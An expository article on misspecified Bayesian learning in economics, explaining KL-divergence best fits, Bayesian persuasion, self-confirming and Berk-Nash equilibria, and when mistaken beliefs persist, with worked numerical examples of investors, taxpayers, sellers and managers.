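# Exploiting receivers who learn with a wrong model over repeated interactions

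## What does it mean to learn with a wrong model?

In economics and statistics, misspecified learning means learning with a model of the world that rules out the truth. Someone with such a model may observe carefully, draw the inferences that probability theory recommends, and still become certain of something false. This matters for people who take advice, because they often rely for years on a better-informed advisor, such as a broker or a consultant, whose interests differ from their own. The person taking the advice, called the receiver, decides what to do, learns from the results, and judges the advisor by them. Could an advisor in a long relationship keep the receiver in a mistaken understanding that feedback never corrects?

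A receiver who gets bad advice should eventually notice its bad results, but she may still be exploited if her model is wrong. She has to explain the results, and she can only choose among the explanations she is willing to consider.

Some vocabulary makes this precise. A state is the fact that matters for the decision and that the receiver does not know: for an investor, whether a fund will beat the market this year. The prior is the probability that the receiver gives to a state before any news arrives, say 50%. A likelihood is the probability of an observation if a given state holds. Perhaps the investor's broker recommends 90% of the funds that go on to beat the market and 30% of those that do not. Bayes' rule combines the two into a revised probability, the posterior:

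posterior = (prior × likelihood) / (total probability of the observation)

An investor who hears a recommendation therefore raises their probability from 50% to (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75%.

That calculation treated the broker's 90% and 30% as known. Usually the receiver has to learn such figures too, and she starts from a subjective model, which is the set of ways she thinks the world might work. The investor might consider two kinds of broker possible, a skilled one with the figures above and an unskilled one who recommends half of the good funds and half of the bad ones. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, call a subjective model correctly specified if it contains the process that really generates the data, and misspecified if it does not. If the broker is skilled but also recommends every fund that pays a commission, the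 investor's model is misspecified because it doesn't include such a broker.

Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, defines a misspecified learner as one whose prior gives the truth zero probability. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood of the evidence, so enough evidence can raise a very small probability, but no amount can raise a probability of zero.

### The best fit among false answers

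Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, but a learner is sure that the probability is either 0.3 or 0.8 and thinks the two equally likely. Each head multiplies the learner's odds in favor of 0.8 by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. Each tail multiplies the odds in favor of 0.3 by 0.7/0.2, or 3.5. Heads come up more often, but each tail shifts the odds more, so it is not obvious which value the learner will end up favoring.

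The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence settles it. For a true distribution q and a candidate p, it is the average log-likelihood advantage of q over p when the data come from q:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) · ln[q(y) / p(y)], summed over the possible observations y

The divergence is zero when p and q are the same and positive otherwise. For the coin there are only two observations to sum over:

- for 0.3: 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.3) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.7) ≈ 0.192
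- for 0.8: 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.2) ≈ 0.105

The value 0.8 has the smaller divergence, which makes it the best fit within the model, and the learner becomes certain of it.

Divergence is the relevant measure of closeness because it determines how the posterior odds change as flips accumulate. The posterior odds between two candidates are the prior odds times a likelihood ratio for each flip, so the log odds are the log prior odds plus a sum of log likelihood ratios. By the law of large numbers, the average term of that sum approaches the difference between the two divergences, here 0.192 − 0.105 = 0.087 per flip in favor of 0.8. The prior's contribution stays fixed while the sum keeps growing. After 100 flips with 60 heads, the odds for 0.8 over 0.3 are about 6,200 to 1, and after 200 flips in the same proportion they are about 39 million to 1.

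Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that with enough data the posterior concentrates on a particular set of parameter values, whether or not the learner's subjective model contains the truth. For independent observations from a fixed source, and under some regularity conditions, these are the values whose distributions have the smallest KL divergence from the truth. If the model contains the truth, the learner comes to believe it, because its divergence is zero. Otherwise, the learner becomes just as confident in the best fit. Esponda and Pouzo add that belief in any group of clearly worse candidates shrinks exponentially, at a rate that depends on how much worse they fit.

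The best fit is not always the nearest number. If the coin's true chance of heads were 0.555, the learner would settle on 0.3, even though 0.8 is closer.

A learner can also be certain of a value that fits the data badly. If she is sure that the chance of heads is 0.8, she should expect about 80 heads in 100 flips, give or take 4. Sixty heads is five standard deviations short, and a statistician checking the model from outside would reject it. Bayes' rule doesn't detect the poor fit because it only compares the permitted values with one another, and 60 heads is even less likely if the chance is 0.3. In an extreme case from Liang, a learner believes that a signal reads "a" with probability q, which is above one half, if the state is A, and with probability 1 − q if the state is B. The signal then reads "a" every time. The learner grows ever more certain of A, although such a run becomes less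 and less probable under either state, and she still expects a share 1 − q of future signals to read "b".

A learner with a wrong model may never become certain of one value. Suppose the true chance of heads is 0.5 and the learner considers only 0.25 and 0.75. The two values fit equally well, so the log odds between them follow a random walk with no drift. Esponda and Pouzo, who credit the example to Berk, show that the learner swings forever between being nearly certain of one value and nearly certain of the other.

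### An advisor and a receiver who understands the advice

Unlike the coin, an advisor has an interest in what the learner believes. The standard starting point for studying advisors is a receiver who makes no mistakes. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor (the advisor) who wants convictions and a judge (the receiver) who wants just verdicts. Both start from a 30% probability that the defendant is guilty. The judge convicts if that probability is at least 50%, so without further evidence she acquits.

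The prosecutor chooses an investigation, which means deciding whom to call as a witness and which forensic tests to order. If he chose one that always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30% of defendants. He can get more convictions with a less accurate one. Suppose the investigation points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Of ten typical defendants, three are guilty and seven innocent, so it points to guilt for six, half of whom are guilty. A judge who sees that result puts the probability of guilt at exactly 50% and convicts (in the model, she resolves ties in the prosecutor's favor). When the investigation points to innocence, she is certain the defendant is innocent and acquits, so the overall conviction rate is 60%.

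The judge's beliefs are accurate throughout. She puts the probability of guilt at 50% in six cases out of ten and at 0% in the other four, and the average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, the prior she began with. Kamenica and Gentzkow call a distribution of posteriors with this property Bayes-plausible, and they prove that this is the only restriction that rational updating places on the advisor. The prosecutor exploits the fact that the judge convicts once the probability reaches 50%, so a guilty verdict needs no stronger evidence. The judge gains nothing from the exchange, because she reaches the just verdict 70% of the time, as she would have by acquitting everyone.

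In the model, the judge knows the prior, which investigation the prosecutor chose, and how often it would point to guilt for a guilty or an innocent defendant. She also knows that he designed it to maximize convictions and that he reports the result honestly, as the law requires. The prosecutor has what economists call commitment, which means that he fixes the investigation before he learns what it will show and cannot hide or alter the result afterwards. If someone later established the truth in every case, the judge would find that half of the people she convicted were innocent, just as she had expected, so she would have no reason to change her beliefs.

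In an exercise in Liang's notes, the reader lacks one piece of that knowledge because she misjudges the slant of a news source. The exercise can be put in terms of a company that is either sound or in trouble. The source receives a series of private signals about the company, each correct with probability 75%. It passes on every favorable signal and reports some fraction of the unfavorable ones as favorable. The reader knows about the slant and is convinced that this fraction is one half. She therefore expects 87.5% of reports to be favorable if the company is sound and 62.5% if it is in trouble.

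Suppose that the company is in trouble and that the source reports 80% of unfavorable indications as favorable. Then 85% of its reports are favorable. This is much closer to the 87.5% the reader expects from a sound company than to the 62.5% she expects from a troubled one, so she becomes certain that the company is sound. The same happens whenever the source turns more than about 69% of unfavorable indications into favorable reports. Below that, she reaches the right conclusion about the company, even though she is still wrong about the source unless the true fraction is one half. A reader with a wrong model can therefore still learn the truth about the company, but making some allowance for bias does not guarantee that she will. Her conclusion depends on which possibility her model allows best fits the reports she sees.

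### Three causes of lasting error

Not every stubborn mistake comes from a wrong model, and the remedy depends on the cause.

Sometimes the receiver has too little data. An investor who has heard three recommendations still believes more or less what she believed at the start. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) notes that the influence of the prior decreases as the sample grows, so more data is enough to fix this problem. Even an extreme prior is overcome fairly quickly. If the learner with the coin had given 0.6 a prior probability of one in a million, it would typically have taken roughly 130 flips for 0.6 to look as likely as 0.8.

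In other cases the receiver has plenty of data, but none that bears on the mistake. An advertiser wants to know how sales depend on her spending, and average sales are actually 10 plus 2 for every unit spent. If she always spends 5 units, she sees average sales of 20, which fit a baseline of 15 and an effect of 1 just as well. Her model includes the true explanation, but more months at the same budget will never separate it from the false one. She would have to vary her spending. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) proves that a learner who sets her action by her current beliefs generally fails to vary it enough. As her beliefs settle, each revision changes her spending a little less, and the smaller change teaches her less. If her spending responds smoothly to her beliefs, and responds even to revisions that leave predicted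 sales unchanged, the probability that she ever fully learns the truth is zero. Game theorists call this kind of resting point a self-confirming equilibrium, in which beliefs match everything people observe but may be wrong about what they don't observe.

The truth may also be something the receiver does not consider. Jewson points out that more data generally do not help in this case, and can make matters worse by making her surer. Her posterior narrows around the best fit, and the range she regards as 95% likely to contain the answer no longer has that guarantee. Different data might change which false answer fits best, but cannot lead her to an answer she has ruled out. Jewson also observes that the assumptions behind a Bayesian analysis almost never hold exactly, so nearly everyone learns with a wrong model, and what matters is whether the error leads to bad decisions.

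Learning with a wrong model also covers people who do not seem to follow Bayes' rule. Bohren and Hauser (2024), in *Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification*, show that many biased ways of updating, such as overreaction and confirmation bias, can be rewritten as applying Bayes' rule correctly to a wrong model. The main exception is an updating rule that moves beliefs in the same direction whatever the evidence.

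People who learn with a wrong model often also miss some of the data. An investor who trusts her broker buys the funds he recommends and may never look at how the others did. Her model guides her choices, which determine the evidence she uses to judge the model. Berk's theorem does not cover her case, because it assumes that the learner's actions do not affect how the data arrive. Esponda and Pouzo instead use Berk-Nash equilibrium, in which the best fit is measured against the data that the learner's own actions produce.

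## When is a mistaken belief stable?

A mistaken belief is stable when the choices based on it produce no evidence that would change it. An advisor who profits from the receiver's mistake has to keep her from seeing such evidence if her model includes the truth, but when it doesn't, he may be able to show her all the evidence without correcting her belief.

### A belief that nobody tests

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines an equilibrium in which each player does what is best given her beliefs about how the others play, and those beliefs are correct along the path of play, meaning the moves that players actually make. Nash equilibrium, the standard solution concept of game theory, also requires correct beliefs about the moves that nobody makes.

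The idea also applies to one person facing an uncertain world. Suppose a manager can give each project to an outside consultant or to her own staff. She knows from long experience that the consultant succeeds 40% of the time. Her staff would succeed 60% of the time, but she has never tried them. She thinks their success rate is either 60% or 10%, and gives the higher figure a probability of 25%. She therefore expects them to succeed 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 10% = 22.5% of the time, so she hires the consultant.

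Her model is correctly specified, since it includes the true 60%. But the consultant's results are equally likely whichever figure is true of her staff, so she learns nothing about it from them. After a thousand projects she still assigns the true figure a probability of 25%, and everything she has seen has matched her expectations.

A single in-house project could change her mind. A success is six times as likely at a rate of 60% as at 10%, so it would raise her probability for the higher rate to 67% and her expected success rate to 43%, just above the consultant's. A failure would make her more pessimistic, but a longer trial would almost certainly show her which rate is correct. After 20 projects with 12 successes, the odds would be about a million to one in favor of 60%.

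Whether she runs the trial depends on how much she cares about later projects. She expects it to lower her chance of success on one project by 17.5 percentage points, but if her staff turn out to be good, her chance rises by 20 points on every project after that. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, explain that people who care only about the present do not experiment, so any self-confirming equilibrium can last. More patient people experiment more, and enough patience rules out outcomes that are not Nash equilibria.

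Mistakes that lead people to act are easier to discover. If the manager had overrated her staff, she would have used them and seen the results. Fudenberg and Levine give the example of a ruler who taxes farmers heavily only in wartime, which is half the time. High taxes bring in four units of grain and low taxes bring in one, so an econometrician recommends always taxing heavily. The farmers then stop planting, because they had planted only in the hope of a low-tax year, and the ruler soon discovers the mistake because revenue falls to zero.

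A trial can also mislead if it tests the wrong thing. In another of Fudenberg and Levine's examples, an international agency sets policy for two countries that grant monopolies to foreign investors. A unit of investment is worth 3 in total under a monopoly and 4 under competition. Occasionally one country refuses to grant monopolies, and the investor moves everything to the other, leaving the first with nothing. The agency concludes that countries need monopolies to attract investment. If both countries refused monopolies at the same time, the investor would stay and each country would get 4. The refusals reinforce the agency's mistake because they test competition in only one country at a time.

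Some laboratory evidence suggests that people lose money by acting on untested beliefs. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the split, both get nothing. Fudenberg and Levine report that proposers incur losses they could have discovered only by trying other offers, and that these losses are three to five times what responders knowingly give up by rejecting. But subjects usually play only about ten rounds, which leaves little time to experiment. Fudenberg and Levine doubt that businesses, which get far more feedback on their prices, make the same kind of mistake for long.

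### Best fit when actions produce the data

The manager could have learned the truth from the right evidence. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, also allow for people who could not, because their model excludes it. For one person, let σ(a) be the share of the time she takes action a. Let Q(y|a) be the true probability of result y after that action, and Qθ(y|a) the probability according to a hypothesis θ in her subjective model. The misfit of θ is its KL divergence from the truth, averaged over the actions she takes:

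K(σ, θ) = Σ σ(a) · Σ Q(y|a) · ln[Q(y|a) / Qθ(y|a)], where the first sum runs over actions a and the second over results y

Her behavior σ is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if she could hold some belief that meets two conditions:

- Optimality: every action she takes with positive frequency gives her the highest expected payoff under that belief.
- Best fit: the belief gives positive probability only to hypotheses that make K(σ, θ) as small as possible.

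The weights σ(a) link the two conditions. An action she takes 90% of the time gets 90% of the weight in judging fit, and an action she never takes gets none, so her beliefs about untried actions can be anything her model permits.

Economists call data endogenous when they depend on the learner's own actions in this way. An example from Esponda and Pouzo's 2026 survey, with numbers added here, is an overconfident worker whose average output is (ability + effort) × return. Her true ability is 2 and the true return is 6, but she is certain that her ability is 5 and tries to learn the return. If effort reduces her payoff by half its square, her best effort equals the return she believes in.

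Suppose she starts at the right effort, 6. Output averages (2 + 6) × 6 = 48. She thinks ability and effort add up to 11, so she infers a return of 48/11, or about 4.4, and cuts her effort to match. Output falls to about 38, from which she infers a return of about 4.1, and she cuts her effort again. Her effort eventually settles at 4, a third below the right level. Output then averages (2 + 4) × 6 = 36, which matches the (5 + 4) × 4 she expects.

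Under mild conditions, every problem of this kind has at least one Berk-Nash equilibrium, although it may require a person to alternate between actions. Esponda and Pouzo describe a seller who can charge 2 or 10. She sells 34 units on average at the low price and 2 at the high one, so the low price earns 68 and the high price 20. She believes that sales equal a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The true averages fit only a = 42 and b = 4, which she rules out.

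If the seller always charges 2, the line that best fits her sales has a = 40 and b = 3. It predicts 10 sales and revenue of 100 at the high price, so she wants to raise her price. If she always charges 10, every line that fits her sales predicts revenue of at least 53 at the low price, so she wants to lower it. In the only equilibrium, she charges 2 in 35 periods out of 36 and believes that a = 40 and b = 10/3, so she expects revenue of about 67 at either price. When she charges 10, she expects to sell 6.7 units but sells 2 on average. Her line fits sales at the high price badly, but those sales get only 1/36 of the weight in the fit.

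The usual proof that a Nash equilibrium exists does not work here because it requires a mixture of two best responses to also be a best response. Two hypotheses may fit the data equally well, with a different action best under each, while no single belief justifies mixing the two actions. Esponda and Pouzo get around this by adding small random shocks to payoffs and looking for a belief that leads to actions whose data support that same belief. They then let the shocks shrink to zero.

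The result needs a restriction on dogmatic models. Suppose action A succeeds a quarter of the time and action B three quarters, and a learner considers only two hypotheses. Under the first, A never succeeds and B succeeds three quarters of the time, and her payoffs make her prefer A. Under the second, both succeed a quarter of the time, and she prefers B. If she always takes B, the first hypothesis fits better, so she prefers A. If she takes A at all, it sometimes succeeds, which rules out the first hypothesis, so she prefers B. No pattern of choices is therefore stable. Esponda and Pouzo exclude such cases by requiring that, for any hypothesis that rules out a possible event, the model also include hypotheses close to it that rule out no possible event.

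### A progressive tax mistaken for a flat one

In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a person knows how her effort turns into income but assumes that she pays a constant tax rate, when the true schedule is progressive. She knows the rate on her bill varies from year to year, but she attributes the variation to chance, such as changes in tax credits.

Suppose the average tax rate, in percent, is a quarter of her income in thousands of dollars. She pays 20% on $80,000, which is $16,000, and 25% on $100,000, which is $25,000. The marginal rate, the tax on one more dollar, is twice the average rate, so it is 40% at $80,000 and 50% at $100,000. Each additional dollar takes more effort to earn. It would take 60 cents to compensate her for the effort of earning one more dollar at $80,000, and 75 cents at $100,000.

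Her best choice is to earn $80,000, where she keeps 60 cents of the next dollar and earning it costs her 60 cents of effort. But her bill at that income shows a rate of 20%, so she concludes she would keep 80 cents of the next dollar, and she works more. She is content only at $100,000, where the bill shows 25% and she thinks she keeps 75 cents of the next dollar, equal to her cost of effort, when she really keeps 50. The last $20,000 of income brings her $11,000 after tax and costs her $13,500 in effort, so the mistake costs her $2,500 a year.

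To see why more bills don't help, suppose her income varies by luck and is $90,000 in half of the years and $110,000 in the other half. Her bills show rates of 22.5% and 27.5%. In her model, the hypothesis that fits best is the constant rate θ with the smallest average squared distance from the rates she sees:

average squared distance = (θ − 0.25)² + 0.025²

The first term is zero at 25%, so that is the rate she infers. The second term is the part of the pattern that no constant rate can explain, and it stays the same however many years she observes. More bills only make her more certain that the rate is 25% rather than, say, 24% or 26%. Her bills contain evidence against a flat rate, since her tax rises by $10,000 when her income rises by $20,000. She attributes this to luck with credits because she doesn't consider that the rate might rise with income.

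A different wrong model would have done no harm. Suppose she believed that her tax was a constant share of her income plus or minus a fixed amount. At $100,000 she would compare good years with bad ones and infer that she pays 50% on each extra dollar, so she would work less. She would settle at $80,000, believing that she pays 40% of her income minus a credit of $15,750. The credit doesn't exist and the marginal rate isn't constant, but she has the right marginal rate at the income she chooses. Esponda and Pouzo show that this holds for smooth progressive schedules in general, if the luck in her income is normally distributed.

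### Unseen evidence and inconceivable truths

Both older concepts, self-confirming equilibrium and Nash equilibrium, are special cases of Berk-Nash equilibrium. If a person's model includes the truth, the truth has zero divergence, so any other hypothesis that fits as well must predict the results of her actions perfectly. It can be wrong only about actions she doesn't take, so the equilibrium is self-confirming. The manager is in this position because both hypotheses about her staff have zero divergence as long as she uses only the consultant. If all the best-fitting hypotheses also agree about the actions she doesn't take, she is right about those too, and the equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, which for someone acting alone means making the best choice given the facts.

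A model counts as correctly specified if it can reproduce the true probabilities, even if its account of the causes is wrong. Esponda and Pouzo describe a government that thinks inflation lowers unemployment, but only unexpected inflation does. When the public's expectations are fixed, both theories predict the same relation between inflation and unemployment, and the government can fit it exactly. In equilibrium, it chooses the same policy as a government that understands the difference.

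Experimenting helps much less when the model excludes the truth. Suppose the overconfident worker, who has settled on an effort of 4, tries an effort of 6. She would expect output of 44 and get 48, but she would revise only her estimate of the return. If she spent half her time at each level, the best fit would be a return of about 4.2, still far below the true 6. To get any closer, she would have to revise her belief about her ability, which she is certain of.

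In some cases the misleading evidence arrives every day. Esponda and Pouzo analyze a story from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about an instructor who praises or criticizes a student's performance and then watches a second one. Suppose the two performances are independent, so the comments have no effect. The student will usually do better after a poor performance and worse after a very good one, because such performances are unusual. An instructor who ignores this regression to the mean concludes that criticism helps and praise does harm. If she criticizes every below-average performance and praises the rest, she will estimate each effect at 0.8 standard deviations.

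She then starts criticizing good performances too, up to the point where the damage to her reputation for honesty outweighs the improvement she expects. For one value of that damage, she criticizes 84% of performances. If she doesn't care about her reputation at all, she criticizes everyone. Each day's results seem to support her, but her records would also show that second performances do not depend on first ones. If her model let the link between the two performances vary, she would learn from the same records that her comments do nothing.

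### When today's choice changes tomorrow's situation

A choice often changes the next problem a person faces, which has not happened in the cases so far. For example, someone who accepts a job today is not looking for one tomorrow. *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016) extends the concept to such problems. It measures fit by how often the person is in each situation and takes each action there, and requires that her strategy actually produce these frequencies over time. The optimality condition now includes future payoffs as well as the immediate one.

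One of their examples is a worker who does not realize that people lose their jobs more often when new jobs are scarce. Suppose good and bad months are equally likely. In good months, 2% of workers lose their jobs and 60% of unemployed workers get an offer. In bad months, the figures are 10% and 20%. The average chance of an offer is 40%, but most job losses happen in bad months, so a worker who has just lost her job gets an offer only about 27% of the time.

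She observes offers only when she is out of work. She sees the 40% chance if she turned a job down and the 27% chance if she was dismissed. Her estimate falls between the two, so she is too pessimistic and accepts wages that she should refuse. As she accepts more jobs, more of her time out of work follows a dismissal, which lowers her estimate further.

The equilibrium conditions treat a person's belief as fixed, but a patient person knows she will go on learning, and in these problems that can make an option less attractive. In an example from Esponda and Pouzo, an investor can take a safe payment of 2/3 now, or pay 1/3 to wait for one of two gambles. Each gamble pays 3 under one of two hypotheses and nothing under the other, and she thinks the hypotheses equally likely. If her belief stayed fixed, she would value either gamble at 1.5, so waiting would look good. But she learns which hypothesis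 is true from the gamble she gets, and she always gets the one that pays nothing. A learner who foresees this takes the safe payment, even though no Berk-Nash equilibrium includes that choice if she is patient enough. For patient people, Esponda and Pouzo therefore link resting points to equilibria only under "exhaustive learning", where the person believes nothing she could do would teach her anything more.

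That condition still allows errors about untried actions, because someone who is certain that an option is bad expects to learn nothing by trying it. Esponda and Pouzo remove these errors with a stricter concept, perfect Berk-Nash equilibrium. They require the person to take every available action in every situation with at least some small probability, find the equilibria with exhaustive learning, and let that probability shrink toward zero. Only the limits of these equilibria count as perfect. This would rule out the manager's mistaken belief, because even rare in-house projects would eventually reveal how good her staff are. It would not rule out the taxpayer's, because occasional years of unusual effort would shift her estimate only slightly, and the estimate would return to 25% as those years became rarer.

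Both kinds of error appear in Esponda and Pouzo's example of a person who divides her income between spending and investment. She invests a larger share in periods when she has less need to spend. Investment is also less productive in those periods, but she believes the two are unrelated. In one equilibrium she thinks investment yields nothing and never invests, so she never learns that she is wrong. A little forced investment would correct her, so that equilibrium is not perfect. In another she invests regularly but too little, because she has seen her largest investments do poorly and blames their size. Forcing her to invest a little more often would not remove that error, because she would still invest the most when returns were low.

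## Does learning settle on the mistaken belief?

A Berk-Nash equilibrium describes where a learner's actions could settle, but she may never get there. Esponda and Pouzo show that if her action settles, it settles on an equilibrium action. But learners drift away from some equilibria and reach others only from certain starting beliefs, and in some problems their actions never settle.

### A seller who keeps changing her price

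The seller who can charge 2 or 10, and who underestimates how sharply demand falls with price, never settles on either price, because charging one for a long time makes the other look better. The economist Yaw Nyarko discovered this kind of cycle in 1991. He also showed that the seller's price would converge to the best one if the seller's model were correct.

Her best-fitting demand line depends on how often she has charged each price. If she has charged 10 in less than 1/36 of periods, the line makes 10 look better, and above that share it makes 2 look better. Leaving aside random variation in sales, if she has charged 10 in ten of the first 360 periods, the share is exactly 1/36. One more period at 10 raises the share above 1/36, so she charges 2 until period 396, when the share is back to 1/36 and she is ready to try 10 again. The 35 periods at 2 after each trial undo the small correction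 it made to her belief.

So her price never converges, but the share of periods at each price does. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2021) developed a general method for proving this. Let σ be the share of periods at the high price. Each new period moves a long-run average by less than the one before, so they measure time on a scale that slows down to match. On that scale, σ moves almost exactly as follows:

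- if σ < 1/36, it rises at rate 1 − σ
- if σ > 1/36, it falls at rate σ

Both movements lead to 1/36, so the share converges there with probability one, whatever the seller believed at first. The same argument works whenever the solutions of an equation of this kind converge to a single equilibrium from every starting point.

The cycle costs her little. She earns about 66.7 per period on average, compared with the 68 she would earn by always charging 2. Her average revenue matches what she expects, so she can't tell from it that anything is wrong.

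### Learning that makes matters worse

In other problems the learner does settle, and her attempts to learn take her further from the truth, as they did for the overconfident worker. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, study a person who overrates her own ability and tries to learn about some outside condition. In one version of their model, output in each period is

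output = a + φ − L(e − φ) + noise

Here a is her ability, φ is the outside condition, e is her action, and L is the loss from an action that doesn't match the condition. She is certain of a wrong value of a and learns only about φ.

Suppose she manages a team, φ is the team's quality, and e is how much freedom she gives it, with everything measured in points. For gaps of up to 45 between freedom and quality, the loss is the squared gap divided by 100. Each further point of gap adds 0.9 to the loss, because the loss in this model must rise by less than one point per point of gap. Her ability is 40, but she is sure it is 64. The team's quality is 70, and she believes this at the start.

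She gives the team 70 points of freedom and expects output of 64 + 70 = 134, but gets 110. Since she doesn't question her own ability, she blames the team. A team of quality 50 would explain the result, because 64 + 50 − (70 − 50)²/100 = 110. She therefore cuts its freedom to 50, which lowers output and makes the team look worse still. If she keeps each level of freedom long enough to see the average result clearly, her beliefs develop like this:

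| Freedom she gives | Average output | Team quality she infers |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 110 | 50 |
| 50 | 106 | 42.6 |
| 42.6 | 102.5 | 38.6 |
| 38.6 | 100.2 | 36.2 |
| … | … | … |
| 30 | 94 | 30 |

With the team's freedom at 30, she expects output of 64 + 30 = 94 and gets it. If company rules had fixed the team's freedom at 70, she would have underrated the team by 20 points, with no loss of output. Because she could adjust that freedom in response to what she learned, her error doubled and output fell by 16.

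The more damage a wrong action does, the further she ends up from the right one. If the same gap between freedom and quality did half as much damage, she would settle at about 42 instead of 30. Heidhues and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in general. A more damaging mistake makes her results worse, and she needs a gloomier view of the team to explain them.

Underrating oneself does much less harm than overrating oneself. If the manager thought her ability was 16, 24 points too low instead of 24 too high, the first results would make her overrate the team at 110. She would then give the team far too much freedom, and the poor results would lower her estimate to 85. The estimate would move to 93, then 89, and settle at 90, where she would lose only 4 points of output. Heidhues and colleagues show that in this version of the model, the loss can never exceed the amount by which a person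 underrates herself, while for an overconfident person it can be any multiple of the error.

Overconfidence does no harm if the decision depends only on the sum of ability and team quality. In that case, a manager who chose only her own effort would still underrate her team, but she would get the sum right and choose the right effort.

If only one belief is stable and some other technical conditions hold, the overconfident person's beliefs converge to that belief with probability one. The proof narrows down what she can believe in the long run. Roughly, once the manager has ruled out qualities above 70, she stops giving more than 70 points of freedom. The results she then sees rule out qualities above 50, so she stops giving more than 50, and so on down the table. A similar argument raises the lower limit until only 30 is left. Once she believes the quality is 30, her results match her forecasts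 in both average and spread, so checking her forecast errors would not reveal the mistake.

She may quit before that. Suppose she could take another job worth 100. She would turn it down at first, because she expects 134 from this one, but she would leave when her estimate of the team fell below 36. She could have earned 110 by staying and trusting the team. Her overconfidence makes her give up too soon, although people usually associate overconfidence with persisting too long.

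Heidhues and colleagues support the existence of such spirals mostly with case descriptions, such as managers who respond to a disappointing subordinate with closer control and duller tasks, which lowers performance further. *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, a laboratory study, supports the theory and finds that letting biased people experiment can make their beliefs worse.

Learning can settle on a mistaken belief even without the manager's certainty about her ability. Kaji and colleagues show that people with the same correct model and the same prior can become overconfident or underconfident depending on the results they happen to see. Suppose an advertiser's sales are 10 plus 10 for every unit she spends, and her campaign costs half the square of her spending, so 10 units is best. If she comes to believe in a baseline of 26 and an effect of 8, she spends 8 units and expects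 sales of 90, which is what she gets. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (2026) describes a curve of such false beliefs in a setting where people plan ahead. Kaji and colleagues prove that a learner who doesn't plan ahead very probably stays near one of these beliefs if she starts close enough to it and with enough confidence.

### Mistakes that draw learners in

Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, give the sharpest test of which equilibria last, for problems with a finite number of actions and results. Let Θ̂(a) be the set of hypotheses that fit best if the learner always takes action a. An ordinary equilibrium requires a to be optimal under some belief over Θ̂(a). They call a uniformly strict if it is the only optimal action under every such belief:

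A*(ν) = {a} for every belief ν over Θ̂(a), where A*(ν) is the set of actions with the highest expected immediate payoff under ν

One of their examples shows why a single supporting belief is not enough. A shopkeeper can charge 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7. What customers are willing to pay is spread evenly from 3 to 7, but she thinks the range is either 0 to 8 or 2 to 10. At a price of 5, half of them buy, while her two hypotheses predict 3/8 and 5/8, so they fit equally well. The best price is 5 if the range is 2 to 10, but 4 if it is 0 to 8.

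If the seller keeps charging 5, her belief swings between the two hypotheses forever, as the learner's did when two false values fitted the coin equally well. Eventually a run of refusals makes her almost certain of the lower range, and she cuts her price to 4. Three quarters of customers then buy, exactly as the higher range predicts, so she goes back to 5. Her price therefore never settles at 5, even though charging 5 is the only equilibrium.

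Fudenberg and colleagues prove that an action a can be a long-run outcome only if it passes a weaker version of the test, and they call such actions "uniform". For each hypothesis in Θ̂(a), a must be optimal under some belief over the hypotheses that predict the same results from a as that one does. The shopkeeper's price of 5 fails because no such belief makes it optimal once she is sure of the lower range.

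An action a is stable from all nearby beliefs if, for any probability κ > 0, there is an ε > 0 small enough to guarantee the following. If the learner gives a probability above 1 − ε to hypotheses whose predictions for a are within ε of a best fit, she ends up taking a forever with a probability above 1 − κ. Uniformly strict equilibria are stable in this sense however much the learner cares about the future, and no other equilibria are. At beliefs near a uniformly strict equilibrium, a beats every alternative by a clear margin, so experimenting isn't worthwhile. Taking a then produces data that tend to keep her beliefs where they are.

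That result covers only learners whose beliefs start near the equilibrium. Fudenberg and colleagues get a stronger one for learners who think their actions don't affect outcomes. These learners have some chance of settling on each uniformly strict equilibrium, starting from any prior that excludes none of the hypotheses in their model.

In their example, a seller produces one or two units, and a different rival each period sees her choice and then produces one or two. She earns a × (4.5 − a − y), where a is her output and y is the rival's. Two thirds of rivals produce two units if she produces one, but only a third do if she produces two. She thinks that rivals cannot see her choice. If she starts with one unit, she concludes that two thirds of rivals produce two whatever she does. She earns 1.83 on average and thinks that a second unit would lower this to 1.67, so she keeps producing one.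 A second unit would actually raise her average earnings to 2.33, because more rivals would produce only one. If she starts with two units, she sees that only a third of rivals produce two, and she correctly keeps producing two.

A simplified version shows how much depends on luck. Suppose she thinks the share of high-output rivals is either a third or two thirds. Each rival who produces two units doubles her odds in favor of two thirds, and each one who produces one unit halves them. She produces one unit whenever the odds are better than even, and while she does so, two rivals in three push the odds higher. The chance that the odds ever fall back to even is 1 in 8 when they are 8 to 1, and 1 in 1,024 when they are 1,024 to 1.

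When people believe their actions do matter, some starting beliefs can prevent them from ever reaching an equilibrium. Fudenberg and colleagues describe a central bank that would do best to tie its currency to the dollar, because speculators would attack the fixed rate only 10% of the time. The bank thinks the figure could also be 90%. If it is pessimistic enough at the start, it lets the currency float and never learns the true figure, however patient it is. It never gets close to fixing the rate, even though doing so is a uniformly strict equilibrium.

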